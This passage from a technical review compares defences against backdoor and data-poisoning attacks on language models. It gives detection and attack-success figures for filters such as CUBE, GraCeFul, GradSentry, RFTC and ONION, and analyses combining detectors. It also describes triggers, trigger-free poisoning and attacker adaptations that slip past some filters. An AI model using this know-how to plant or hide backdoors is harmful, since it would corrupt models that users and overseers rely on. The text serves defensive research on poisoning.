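| NQ | 100 / 35–71 | 98–99.6 / 99.2–99.8 | 100 / 97.4–97.7 |

CUBE's low F1 scores mean that it deleted between 9% and 48% of the clean examples. This may be because CUBE keeps only the largest cluster, while the clean examples in Wu and colleagues' plots of FreebaseQA formed two clusters that were far apart. Losing this clean data lowered accuracy by less than two points on average, but in Wu and colleagues' own tests on WebQA, accuracy under BadNet fell from 47% to 38%.

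On WebQA, GraCeFul and GradSentry make opposite errors. Against the BadNet attack, GraCeFul missed 39 of the 340 poisoned questions but deleted no clean ones. GradSentry caught all 340 but also deleted about 270 clean questions.

### A remnant that did no harm

The 39 questions that GraCeFul missed left an ASR of 0%, whereas fewer than a hundred missed tweets kept a classifier's backdoor almost fully effective on OLID. Even so, a small number of poisoned examples can backdoor a generative model. In *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 made 11 of 12 models insert chosen content in more than 70% of their answers to one kind of task, in each model's most vulnerable configuration.

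The training settings may explain much of the difference. Sun and colleagues trained for six epochs, compared with three for Zhao and colleagues, and used larger LoRA matrices and a learning rate five times as high. They also found that adjusting all parameters at a lower learning rate reduced the average ASR from 43.1% to 4.7%. A filter that seems adequate under some training settings could therefore fail under others.

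Wu et al. and Zhao et al. count only exact matches, so the ASRs are lower bounds. A model that wrote a garbled version of the link sentence would count as safe.

### Other poison rates, clean data and an informed attacker

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with poison rates from 1% to 90%. Averaged over the datasets and attacks, GradSentry caught all the poison at every rate. Its average F1 was 82% at rates up to 5%, because a few false alarms lower F1 a lot when there is little poison. At 1%, for example, WebQA contains only 34 poisoned questions. Above 50%, GradSentry's F1 was 99%, while CUBE and GraCeFul fell to 50% or less because the poison was no longer the minority.

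Wu and colleagues found that GraCeFul lowered the ASR to 0% on WebQA at every poison rate they tested, but clean accuracy fell sharply at rates above 30%. They consider such rates impractical for an attacker, who wants the model to seem normal.

A dataset is more likely to contain no poison than to be 90% poisoned. The table shows the percentage of clean examples that each filter kept.

| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
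|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 79.5 | 52.5 | 89.4 |
| FreebaseQA | 66.2 | 95.7 | 99.9 |
| CoQA | 56.8 | 77.6 | 99.9 |
| NQ | 91.2 | 91.7 | 99.4 |

GraCeFul deleted nearly half of WebQA when the dataset was clean, though it deleted no clean questions when the dataset was poisoned. With no poisoned questions to form a second cluster, the algorithm split the clean questions in two. A user who doesn't know whether an attack has taken place therefore risks losing nearly half of a clean dataset for no benefit.

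Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how GradSentry works and who adds ordinary sentences to the question and puts half or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious text. GradSentry still detected every poisoned example on all four datasets, and the ASR stayed at 0%. But this is a weak test, because the original attacks already placed the malicious text after a correct answer, and the adapted ones keep that text unchanged. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could choose poisoned examples for their low entropy, and they limit their claim of robustness to the attacks they tested.

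### Filtering by the response

If every poisoned response contains the same malicious text, a defender may not need gradients. RFTC, the TF-IDF filter from Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper on intra-class distance, examines only the responses, not the triggers.

RFTC first uses a small reference model to answer every prompt in the dataset. It then splits each training response into sentences and counts how many of each sentence's word pairs also occur in the reference answer. If any sentence has very few in common, RFTC flags the example as suspicious. Deleting every flagged example would remove many clean ones that are merely worded differently from the reference answer. RFTC therefore groups the flagged responses by their TF-IDF scores, using k-means with up to ten clusters. Clean responses vary widely, so it keeps the most spread-out cluster and deletes the others.

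Chen and colleagues tested RFTC with Llama-2-7B on CoQA and two sets of Chinese–English translations, IWSLT and WMT. They used rare words, pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", and SynBkd as triggers. One of the competing filters adapts perturbation to generated text. It rewrites the input, runs a backdoored model on both versions and flags the example if the two outputs differ too much in meaning, as measured by BERTScore. Each cell gives the percentage of poison caught and the percentage of clean examples deleted.

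| Dataset | Trigger | Perturbation | GraCeFul | RFTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT | Rare words | 40.0 / 53.7 | 49.3 / 2.3 | 98.0 / 0.0 |
| IWSLT | Word pairs | 62.8 / 48.9 | 34.0 / 4.0 | 98.1 / 0.0 |
| IWSLT | SynBkd | 13.0 / 37.9 | 97.6 / 3.8 | 97.6 / 0.0 |
| WMT | Rare words | 28.8 / 45.1 | 83.8 / 4.3 | 99.7 / 0.0 |
| WMT | Word pairs | 45.2 / 38.2 | 100.0 / 4.3 | 99.7 / 0.0 |
| WMT | SynBkd | 6.8 / 23.9 | 99.0 / 4.3 | 99.8 / 0.0 |
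| CoQA | Rare words | 61.5 / 74.2 | 100.0 / 20.0 | 96.1 / 0.0 |
| CoQA | Word pairs | 91.2 / 38.9 | 66.7 / 21.1 | 95.9 / 0.0 |
| CoQA | SynBkd | 85.0 / 49.5 | 100.0 / 16.9 | 98.2 / 0.0 |

RFTC lowered the attack success rate to 0% in all nine cases. The perturbation test did worse than random deletion in five of them because it deleted a larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones. ONION, with a threshold of zero, caught all the examples poisoned with rare words but also flagged 59% to 85% of the clean examples.

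GraCeFul was much less reliable here than in the other two studies. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise and to GraCeFul's assumption that there is only one trigger, while the word-based attacks here use several. On WMT with rare words, GraCeFul missed 16% of the poison (roughly 90 examples, judging by the published F1 score), which was enough to leave the ASR at 62%. That is more than twice as many examples as it missed on WebQA, so the two results are compatible.

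RFTC also has weaknesses. It caught just 65% of the rare-word poison on IWSLT when the poison rate was only 1%, and it deleted 9% of the examples in unpoisoned CoQA. It needs a reference model whose answers resemble the correct ones. Chen and colleagues point out that this is feasible for translation but much harder for open-ended writing. No published test compares RFTC directly with GradSentry.

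### Open-ended instructions

Chat models also write emails, stories and code, for which there is no single correct answer. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, poisoned 20% of Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 general instructions, so that the model would answer triggered instructions rudely. They measured the ASR on 218 new instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. One of the triggers, BGM, rewrites text with GPT-4o and uses the resulting style as the trigger.

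| Model | Defence | BadNet | AddSent | SynBkd | BGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 83.5 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 83.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | ONION | 29.4 | 80.6 | 86.6 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 48.6 | 82.1 | 87.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | ONION | 33.5 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 31.8 |

The results are similar to those on BERT: BadNet is easier to stop than backdoors triggered by a fixed sentence or a sentence structure. When the backdoor instead made Qwen3 refuse to answer, ONION raised BadNet's ASR from 42% to 61%. Deleting words can make an instruction incomprehensible, which may itself cause a refusal.

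Kim and Lee's own defence repairs the model instead of filtering the data. The defender plants four extra backdoors during training and then uses 128 clean examples to teach the model to ignore them, which also weakens the attacker's backdoor. The ASR for rude answers fell below 1% in all eight cases. On Qwen3, however, the model answered 77% to 81% of normal instructions properly, compared with 90% for a model trained without poison.

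### Poison without a trigger

In the *PoisonForge* attacks, the poisoned examples all belong to one task, such as writing poems from a title, and their responses mention a chosen country, animal, name or year. After training, the task itself activates the behaviour. There is no trigger word, sentence or style, so ONION has nothing to remove. In some versions, the responses mention different members of a category, such as various Central American countries, which could also make them harder to cluster by their wording. Sun and colleagues did not test any filters.

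Filters have done badly in related tests. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned examples that resemble ordinary training pairs. It reports that most configurations caught none of these examples and that the best F1 was 37.8%. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that activation clustering and spectral signatures failed against a covert poison, although a simple word-frequency check caught every example of an ordinary trigger-word backdoor.

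The alternative is to inspect the model after training. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model's outputs with those of the original model. It runs both models on 141 tasks and selects the three on which their next-token probabilities differ most. It then samples answers to those tasks and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the original model's.

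The audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models. Many of the failures involved attacks that hardly worked. Among the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers, it identified the right task for 45. It also flagged one of 30 clean models. Sun and colleagues also ran a scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers. It flagged none of the 18 poisoned models they tested it on.

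Internal activations were less useful than outputs. When the audit ranked tasks by next-token probabilities, the poisoned task was in the top three for 73 models, but when it ranked them by changes in the last layer's hidden states, this was true for only 25. Ranking by activations put the task in the top three for every model only when Sun and colleagues also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison, which an auditor would rarely have. The audit also needs access to the original model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. When the list omitted that task, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

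## Whether combining families helps

ONION finds odd words but misses fluent sentences. CUBE finds large groups of poisoned examples but can miss a few dozen. Because the families fail on different triggers, running two together might cover more attacks than either alone. A defender can combine them in three basic ways. An OR rule flags a text if at least one detector flags it, an AND rule flags it only if every detector does, and a gate uses one method to choose which texts another method treats.

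### Error rates under the OR and AND rules

Let a₁ and a₂ be two detectors' false acceptance rates (FARs), and r₁ and r₂ their false rejection rates (FRRs). Under the OR rule, a triggered text gets through only if both detectors miss it. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the other, the combined FAR is a₁a₂.

| Rule | FAR | FRR |
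|---|---|---|
| OR | a₁a₂ | r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂ |
| AND | a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂ | r₁r₂ |

Chen and colleagues did not combine any detectors, but these formulas can be applied to their SST-2 results for ONION and RAP. The last two columns are calculated this way, assuming independent errors, and no experiment has confirmed them. Each cell gives FAR and FRR in per cent.

| Trigger | ONION | RAP | OR, calculated | AND, calculated |
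|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 17.4 / 5.7 | 0.6 / 5.1 | 0.1 / 10.5 | 17.9 / 0.3 |
| AddSent | 100.0 / 5.9 | 43.6 / 4.3 | 43.6 / 10.0 | 100.0 / 0.3 |

The OR rule roughly doubles the false alarms for both triggers. It lowers the FAR for BadNet by half a percentage point but doesn't lower it for AddSent, because ONION misses every AddSent text. At an equal number of false alarms, the pair would probably be worse than RAP alone. To keep the combined FRR near 5%, the defender would have to set each detector's FRR to about 2.5%, and lowering RAP's FRR can't reduce the number of texts it misses.

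DAN and STRIP make a better pair on IMDB. STRIP catches all the RIPPLES texts, including the 11.2% that DAN misses, and DAN catches all the LWP texts, every one of which STRIP misses. If their errors were independent, the OR rule would give an average FAR below 0.1% over the six attacks, compared with 3.1% for DAN alone and 27.2% for STRIP alone. But this doesn't prove that the pair beats DAN, because the combined FRR is about 10%, and DAN alone would also miss fewer texts if it could reject that many clean ones.

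### When errors are not independent

If two detectors each miss 20% of triggered texts, their combined FAR under the OR rule is 4% if their misses are independent, 20% if they miss the same texts, and 0% if they have no misses in common. Overlapping false alarms lower the combined FRR. Two detectors that each flag 5% of clean texts together flag 9.75% if their errors are independent and 5% if they flag the same texts. Under the AND rule, overlapping misses lower the FAR and overlapping false alarms raise the FRR.

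The best defences to combine with an OR rule would thus miss different poisoned texts but wrongly flag the same clean ones, and such pairs are probably hard to find. DAN and NAS both look for unusual representations in the same model, so they probably share errors of both kinds. ONION uses GPT-2 and RAP uses the suspect classifier, so independent misses are more plausible. Checking this would require results for each text, but Chen and colleagues report only totals.

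An attacker who trains the model can also make one defence in a pair ineffective. The penalty that pulls triggered representations towards clean ones raised RAP's FAR for BadNet to 98.7% and left ONION's at 17.8%. By the same calculation, the FAR of RAP and ONION together rises from 0.1% to 17.5%, so the pair catches barely more than ONION alone and raises twice as many false alarms. ONION and DAN together would still miss only about 0.3%.

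### Filtering by sentence structure and then by words

The z-score filter from He and colleagues provides an actual test. It first deletes examples whose parse paths correlate too strongly with a label, then those whose words do. Both steps belong to the keyword family. Each cell again gives FAR and FRR in per cent.

| Dataset | Trigger | Words | Parse paths | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
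| SST-2 | BadNet | 0.0 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 16.7 | 0.0 / 16.7 |
| SST-2 | AddSent | 0.0 / 24.6 | 0.5 / 23.6 | 0.0 / 25.3 |
| SST-2 | SynBkd | 1.2 / 26.5 | 0.5 / 25.0 | 0.5 / 26.5 |
| AG News | BadNet | 0.0 / 3.6 | 62.9 / 37.6 | 0.0 / 37.6 |
| AG News | SynBkd | 25.9 / 12.1 | 8.0 / 7.3 | 7.2 / 32.1 |

In 11 of the paper's 12 combinations of dataset and trigger, the sequence has the same FAR as the better of the two filters, so the other filter caught none of the poison that the better one missed. The sequence is still useful to a defender who doesn't know the trigger and so can't tell which filter is better, but it can delete many more clean examples. Against BadNet, the word filter alone caught all the poison and deleted at most 3.6% of the clean examples, while the sequence deleted between 15.5% and 37.6%.

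The two filters' false alarms also overlap. If their errors were independent, the combined FRR for AddSent on SST-2 would be 42.4%, but the measured FRR is 25.3%, barely more than for either filter alone.

SynBkd on AG News is the only case in which the sequence caught more poison than the better of its two defences did alone. If the two had missed poison independently, 2.1% of it would have remained, but the sequence left 7.2%. The sequence's FRR of 32.1% exceeds the sum of the two separate rates (19.4%), which is impossible under a plain OR rule. The paper doesn't explain this. The word filter may have recalculated its scores on the remaining articles and flagged words that had previously been below the cut-off.

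The extra deletions did not help, as the attack success rate (ASR) was still 99.5% after both filters. In *SEEP*, He and colleagues report an ASR of 99.6% for a z-score filter whose error rates on this attack match those of the parse-path filter alone. Combining filters helps only if the remaining poison falls below the amount the backdoor needs. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of the poisoned reviews would still leave about 135 of the 13,500 in He and colleagues' version of SST-2, which may be enough for some triggers.

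### Requiring two signs at once

BFClass applies an AND rule to words, flagging a word only if ELECTRA picks it as the most out of place in its text and does so often enough in texts with the same label. This nearly combines the perplexity and keyword families, although ELECTRA doesn't compute perplexity. Li, Mekala and colleagues removed each condition in turn and measured the share of flagged words that were real triggers.

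| Condition | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label counts only | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| ELECTRA only | 0.3% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three versions found every trigger, so the AND rule removed the false alarms without missing any triggers. On Yelp, the final classifier's F1 score on clean reviews was 50% with both conditions and about 38% with either one alone, because the single-condition versions deleted so many clean reviews.

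BFClass ends with a perturbation test for texts in which ELECTRA did not pick the trigger. This check works like an OR rule, and it increased the share of poisoned texts caught from 72–87% to 95–97%.

All of these triggers were single words, which show both signs. In *WeDef*, Jin, Wang and Shang (2022) also tested BFClass on other triggers. On IMDB, SST-2 and AG News, it left an ASR of at most 16.2% for trigger words, but at least 96.3% for fluent trigger sentences and SynBkd. An AND rule misses any trigger that one of its methods misses, so if ELECTRA never picks a word from the trigger, it doesn't matter how closely the trigger's words track the label.

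### Treating only the texts that a detector flags

BadActs uses NAS as a gate, clipping a text's activations only if NAS counts enough unusual neurons in it. Yi and colleagues varied the share of clean validation texts that NAS may flag. The results are averages over four datasets and four triggers.

| Clean validation texts flagged | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.3% | 27.2% |
| 20% | 93.1% | 23.9% |
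| 30% | 92.9% | 23.1% |
| 40% | 92.6% | 22.7% |
| No gate, every text clipped | 90.7% | 22.3% |

A loose gate that flags 40% of texts raises clean accuracy by 1.9 percentage points compared with clipping every text, and raises the ASR by only 0.3 points. Tightening the gate to flag 10% adds another 0.7 points of accuracy but raises the ASR by a further 4.5 points.

The results behind these averages vary widely. For AddSent on SST-2, the 20% gate raised clean accuracy from 83.3% to 89.5% without changing the ASR. For StyleBkd on HSOL, it raised the ASR from 36.4% to 47.3% and slightly lowered clean accuracy, so clipping everything would have been better.

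NAS and clipping also rely on the same sign, neuron activations outside their normal range. A trigger that keeps activations within that range would pass the gate, and clipping would not remove it even if the gate caught it. AttDef does combine families, using ELECTRA to select suspect texts and attribution to find the influential words in them, but its gate lets synonym triggers through.

### Spreading from a few confident detections

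SEEP uses as seeds the 1% of training examples about which the model was most confident, then adds their neighbours in the representation space. In *SEEP*, He and colleagues compared it with confidence alone and with activation clustering, deleting the same number of examples with each method. LWS is the attack that replaces words with synonyms. The table gives ASRs in per cent.

| Dataset | Trigger | Clustering | Confidence only | SEEP | Clean model |
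|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | AddSent | 100.0 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| SST-2 | LWS | 96.8 | 95.6 | 29.4 | 22.4 |
| QNLI | AddSent | 100.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| QNLI | LWS | 99.2 | 48.8 | 15.6 | 13.4 |

For AddSent, confidence alone is enough. For LWS on SST-2, neither confidence nor clustering has much effect alone, but SEEP, which combines them, brings the ASR to within seven points of a clean model's. This is the best evidence that the two signals can work better together than either does alone. However, part of the gain could come from the different algorithm, since SEEP searches for neighbours while activation clustering uses k-means.

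Spreading also magnifies mistakes in the seeds. When He and colleagues chose seeds by average probability instead of SEEP's score, the seeds included a few clean examples. Spreading then added those examples' neighbours, and the FRR for LWS on QNLI rose from 0.5% to 87.9%. The stopping rule also matters, since a different estimate of seed density raised the ASR for LWS on SST-2 from 29.4% to 51.0%.

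To find labels that look wrong, WeDef first trains a classifier on the texts and the class names, without the dataset's own labels, so that it can't learn the backdoor from the attacker's false labels. Texts whose given label matches the classifier's prediction count as reliable. After two rounds of retraining the classifier on the reliable texts, WeDef trains a BERT model to distinguish the least reliable texts from the most reliable ones, and deletes whatever this model classifies as poison. The BERT model can learn any trigger that the unreliable texts share, whether a word or a sentence structure.

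Jin and colleagues give an example of why a mediocre first classifier is enough. If it is 80% accurate on a two-label task with 5% poison, the reliable texts make up 77% of the data and only 1.3% of them are poisoned. About 17% of the unreliable texts are poisoned, which gives BERT a signal to learn from. Across three datasets and three kinds of trigger, the better of WeDef's two versions left an ASR at most seven percentage points higher than perfect removal did.

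WeDef did this without removing all the poison. After it filtered SynBkd from AG News, about 4% of the remaining articles were still poisoned, yet the ASR was 9.8%. He and colleagues' z-score filter left a smaller share of poisoned articles but an ASR of 99.5%. The poisoned articles that WeDef misses probably already resemble the target label, so a model can learn the label from their content and relies less on the trigger. WeDef's main weakness is that it does not work against clean-label attacks, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, because the labels it checks are correct.

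### Joining two scores and repairing the model

Instead of an OR or AND rule, Hu and colleagues add two scores together in *DUP*:

S = αD + (1 − α)T,

where D is the distance from clean text and T measures how strongly a single direction dominates the changes from layer to layer. They first put both scores on the same scale, and α sets the balance. One very high score can flag a text, and so can two moderately high ones. Both signals come from the representation family, and adding T changed the results little in most tests.

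The larger benefit comes from the next step, in which Hu and colleagues use the flagged texts to make the model unlearn the backdoor. The table shows the percentage of triggered SST-2 texts that the detector missed and the ASR after unlearning, also in per cent.

| Trigger | BERT: missed / ASR | Llama 3B: missed / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.0 / 1.6 | 32.1 / 1.4 |
| AddSent | 0.0 / 0.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 |
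| StyleBkd | 32.1 / 5.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SynBkd | 44.0 / 5.5 | 24.1 / 0.7 |

If a service only rejected flagged texts, most of the 44% of SynBkd texts that got past the detector on BERT would still succeed. The repair stops nearly all of them, because the missed texts share a trigger with the flagged ones. A detector that guides a repair can therefore miss some triggered texts, but the repair can't begin until some have arrived and been caught.

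Both parts of the repair training are necessary. Without the reward for correct answers on clean texts, the ASR fell to zero but the model became unusable. The backdoor remained when training left out the reward for disagreeing with the old model on flagged texts. When the attacker trained the model to hide triggered representations, the ASR after repair rose from 5.8% to 12.3% for StyleBkd and from 5.5% to 8.4% for SynBkd.

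REACT, a defence by You and colleagues based on antidote examples, likewise needs another method or a person to identify the attacker's style first.

### Voting and ensembles

With three detectors, a defender can flag a text if at least two of them do. If each has a FAR of 20% and an FRR of 5%, and their errors are independent, the vote has a FAR of 10.4% and an FRR of 0.7%. The vote lowers both rates, which neither the OR rule nor the AND rule can do.

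Majority voting works only if most of the detectors can detect the trigger. On SST-2 with AddSent, Chen and colleagues reported FARs of 0.3% for DAN, 43.6% for RAP and 100% for ONION. Since ONION flagged none of the triggered texts, a majority would require both DAN and RAP to flag a text. If their errors were independent, the vote would miss 43.8% of triggered texts, compared with 0.3% for DAN alone.

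*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), which concerns images, uses a vote and then an OR rule. It proposes having several models search for triggers and counting a class as poisoned only if, for example, more than half of them find one, which guards against false alarms for whole classes. The defence then deletes a training image if any of its trigger detectors flags it, to avoid missing poisoned images.

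Some ensembles combine classifiers instead of detectors. Hu and colleagues tested one, TextGuard, on SST-2 with BERT. The ASR after defence was 32.5% for BadNet, 45.9% for AddSent, 75.0% for StyleBkd and 43.9% for SynBkd. These rates were lower than ONION's for all four triggers, but far higher than those of the team's own repair.

### The missing test of clustering with other families

A limited search found no published experiment that combines CUBE or activation clustering with ONION, STRIP, RAP or a keyword filter on the same poisoned data. The z-score sequence, BadActs and DUP each combine methods within one family. BFClass and AttDef combine methods from different families, but neither uses clustering. SEEP uses representations and the model's confidence during training, but the second signal belongs to none of the four families.

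The SEEP paper describes training-time and inference-time defences as complementary and suggests combining SEEP with the latter, but doesn't test this. The formulas for independent errors are least reliable for such a combination, because a training-time filter changes the model the detector later inspects. If CUBE removes most of the poison but leaves a weak backdoor, RAP may do worse than it would without CUBE, because RAP relies on triggered predictions being unusually stable. ONION would be unaffected because it finds odd words without using the classifier.

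CUBE followed by ONION therefore looks like the safer pair to try, at least for BadNet. CUBE left BadNet's ASR at 100% on HSOL, but ONION does well against rare words in short texts. The pair is unlikely to help against the fluent biblical style of LLMBkd (You et al.), because its ASR on HSOL and ToxiGen was at least 99% with either defence.
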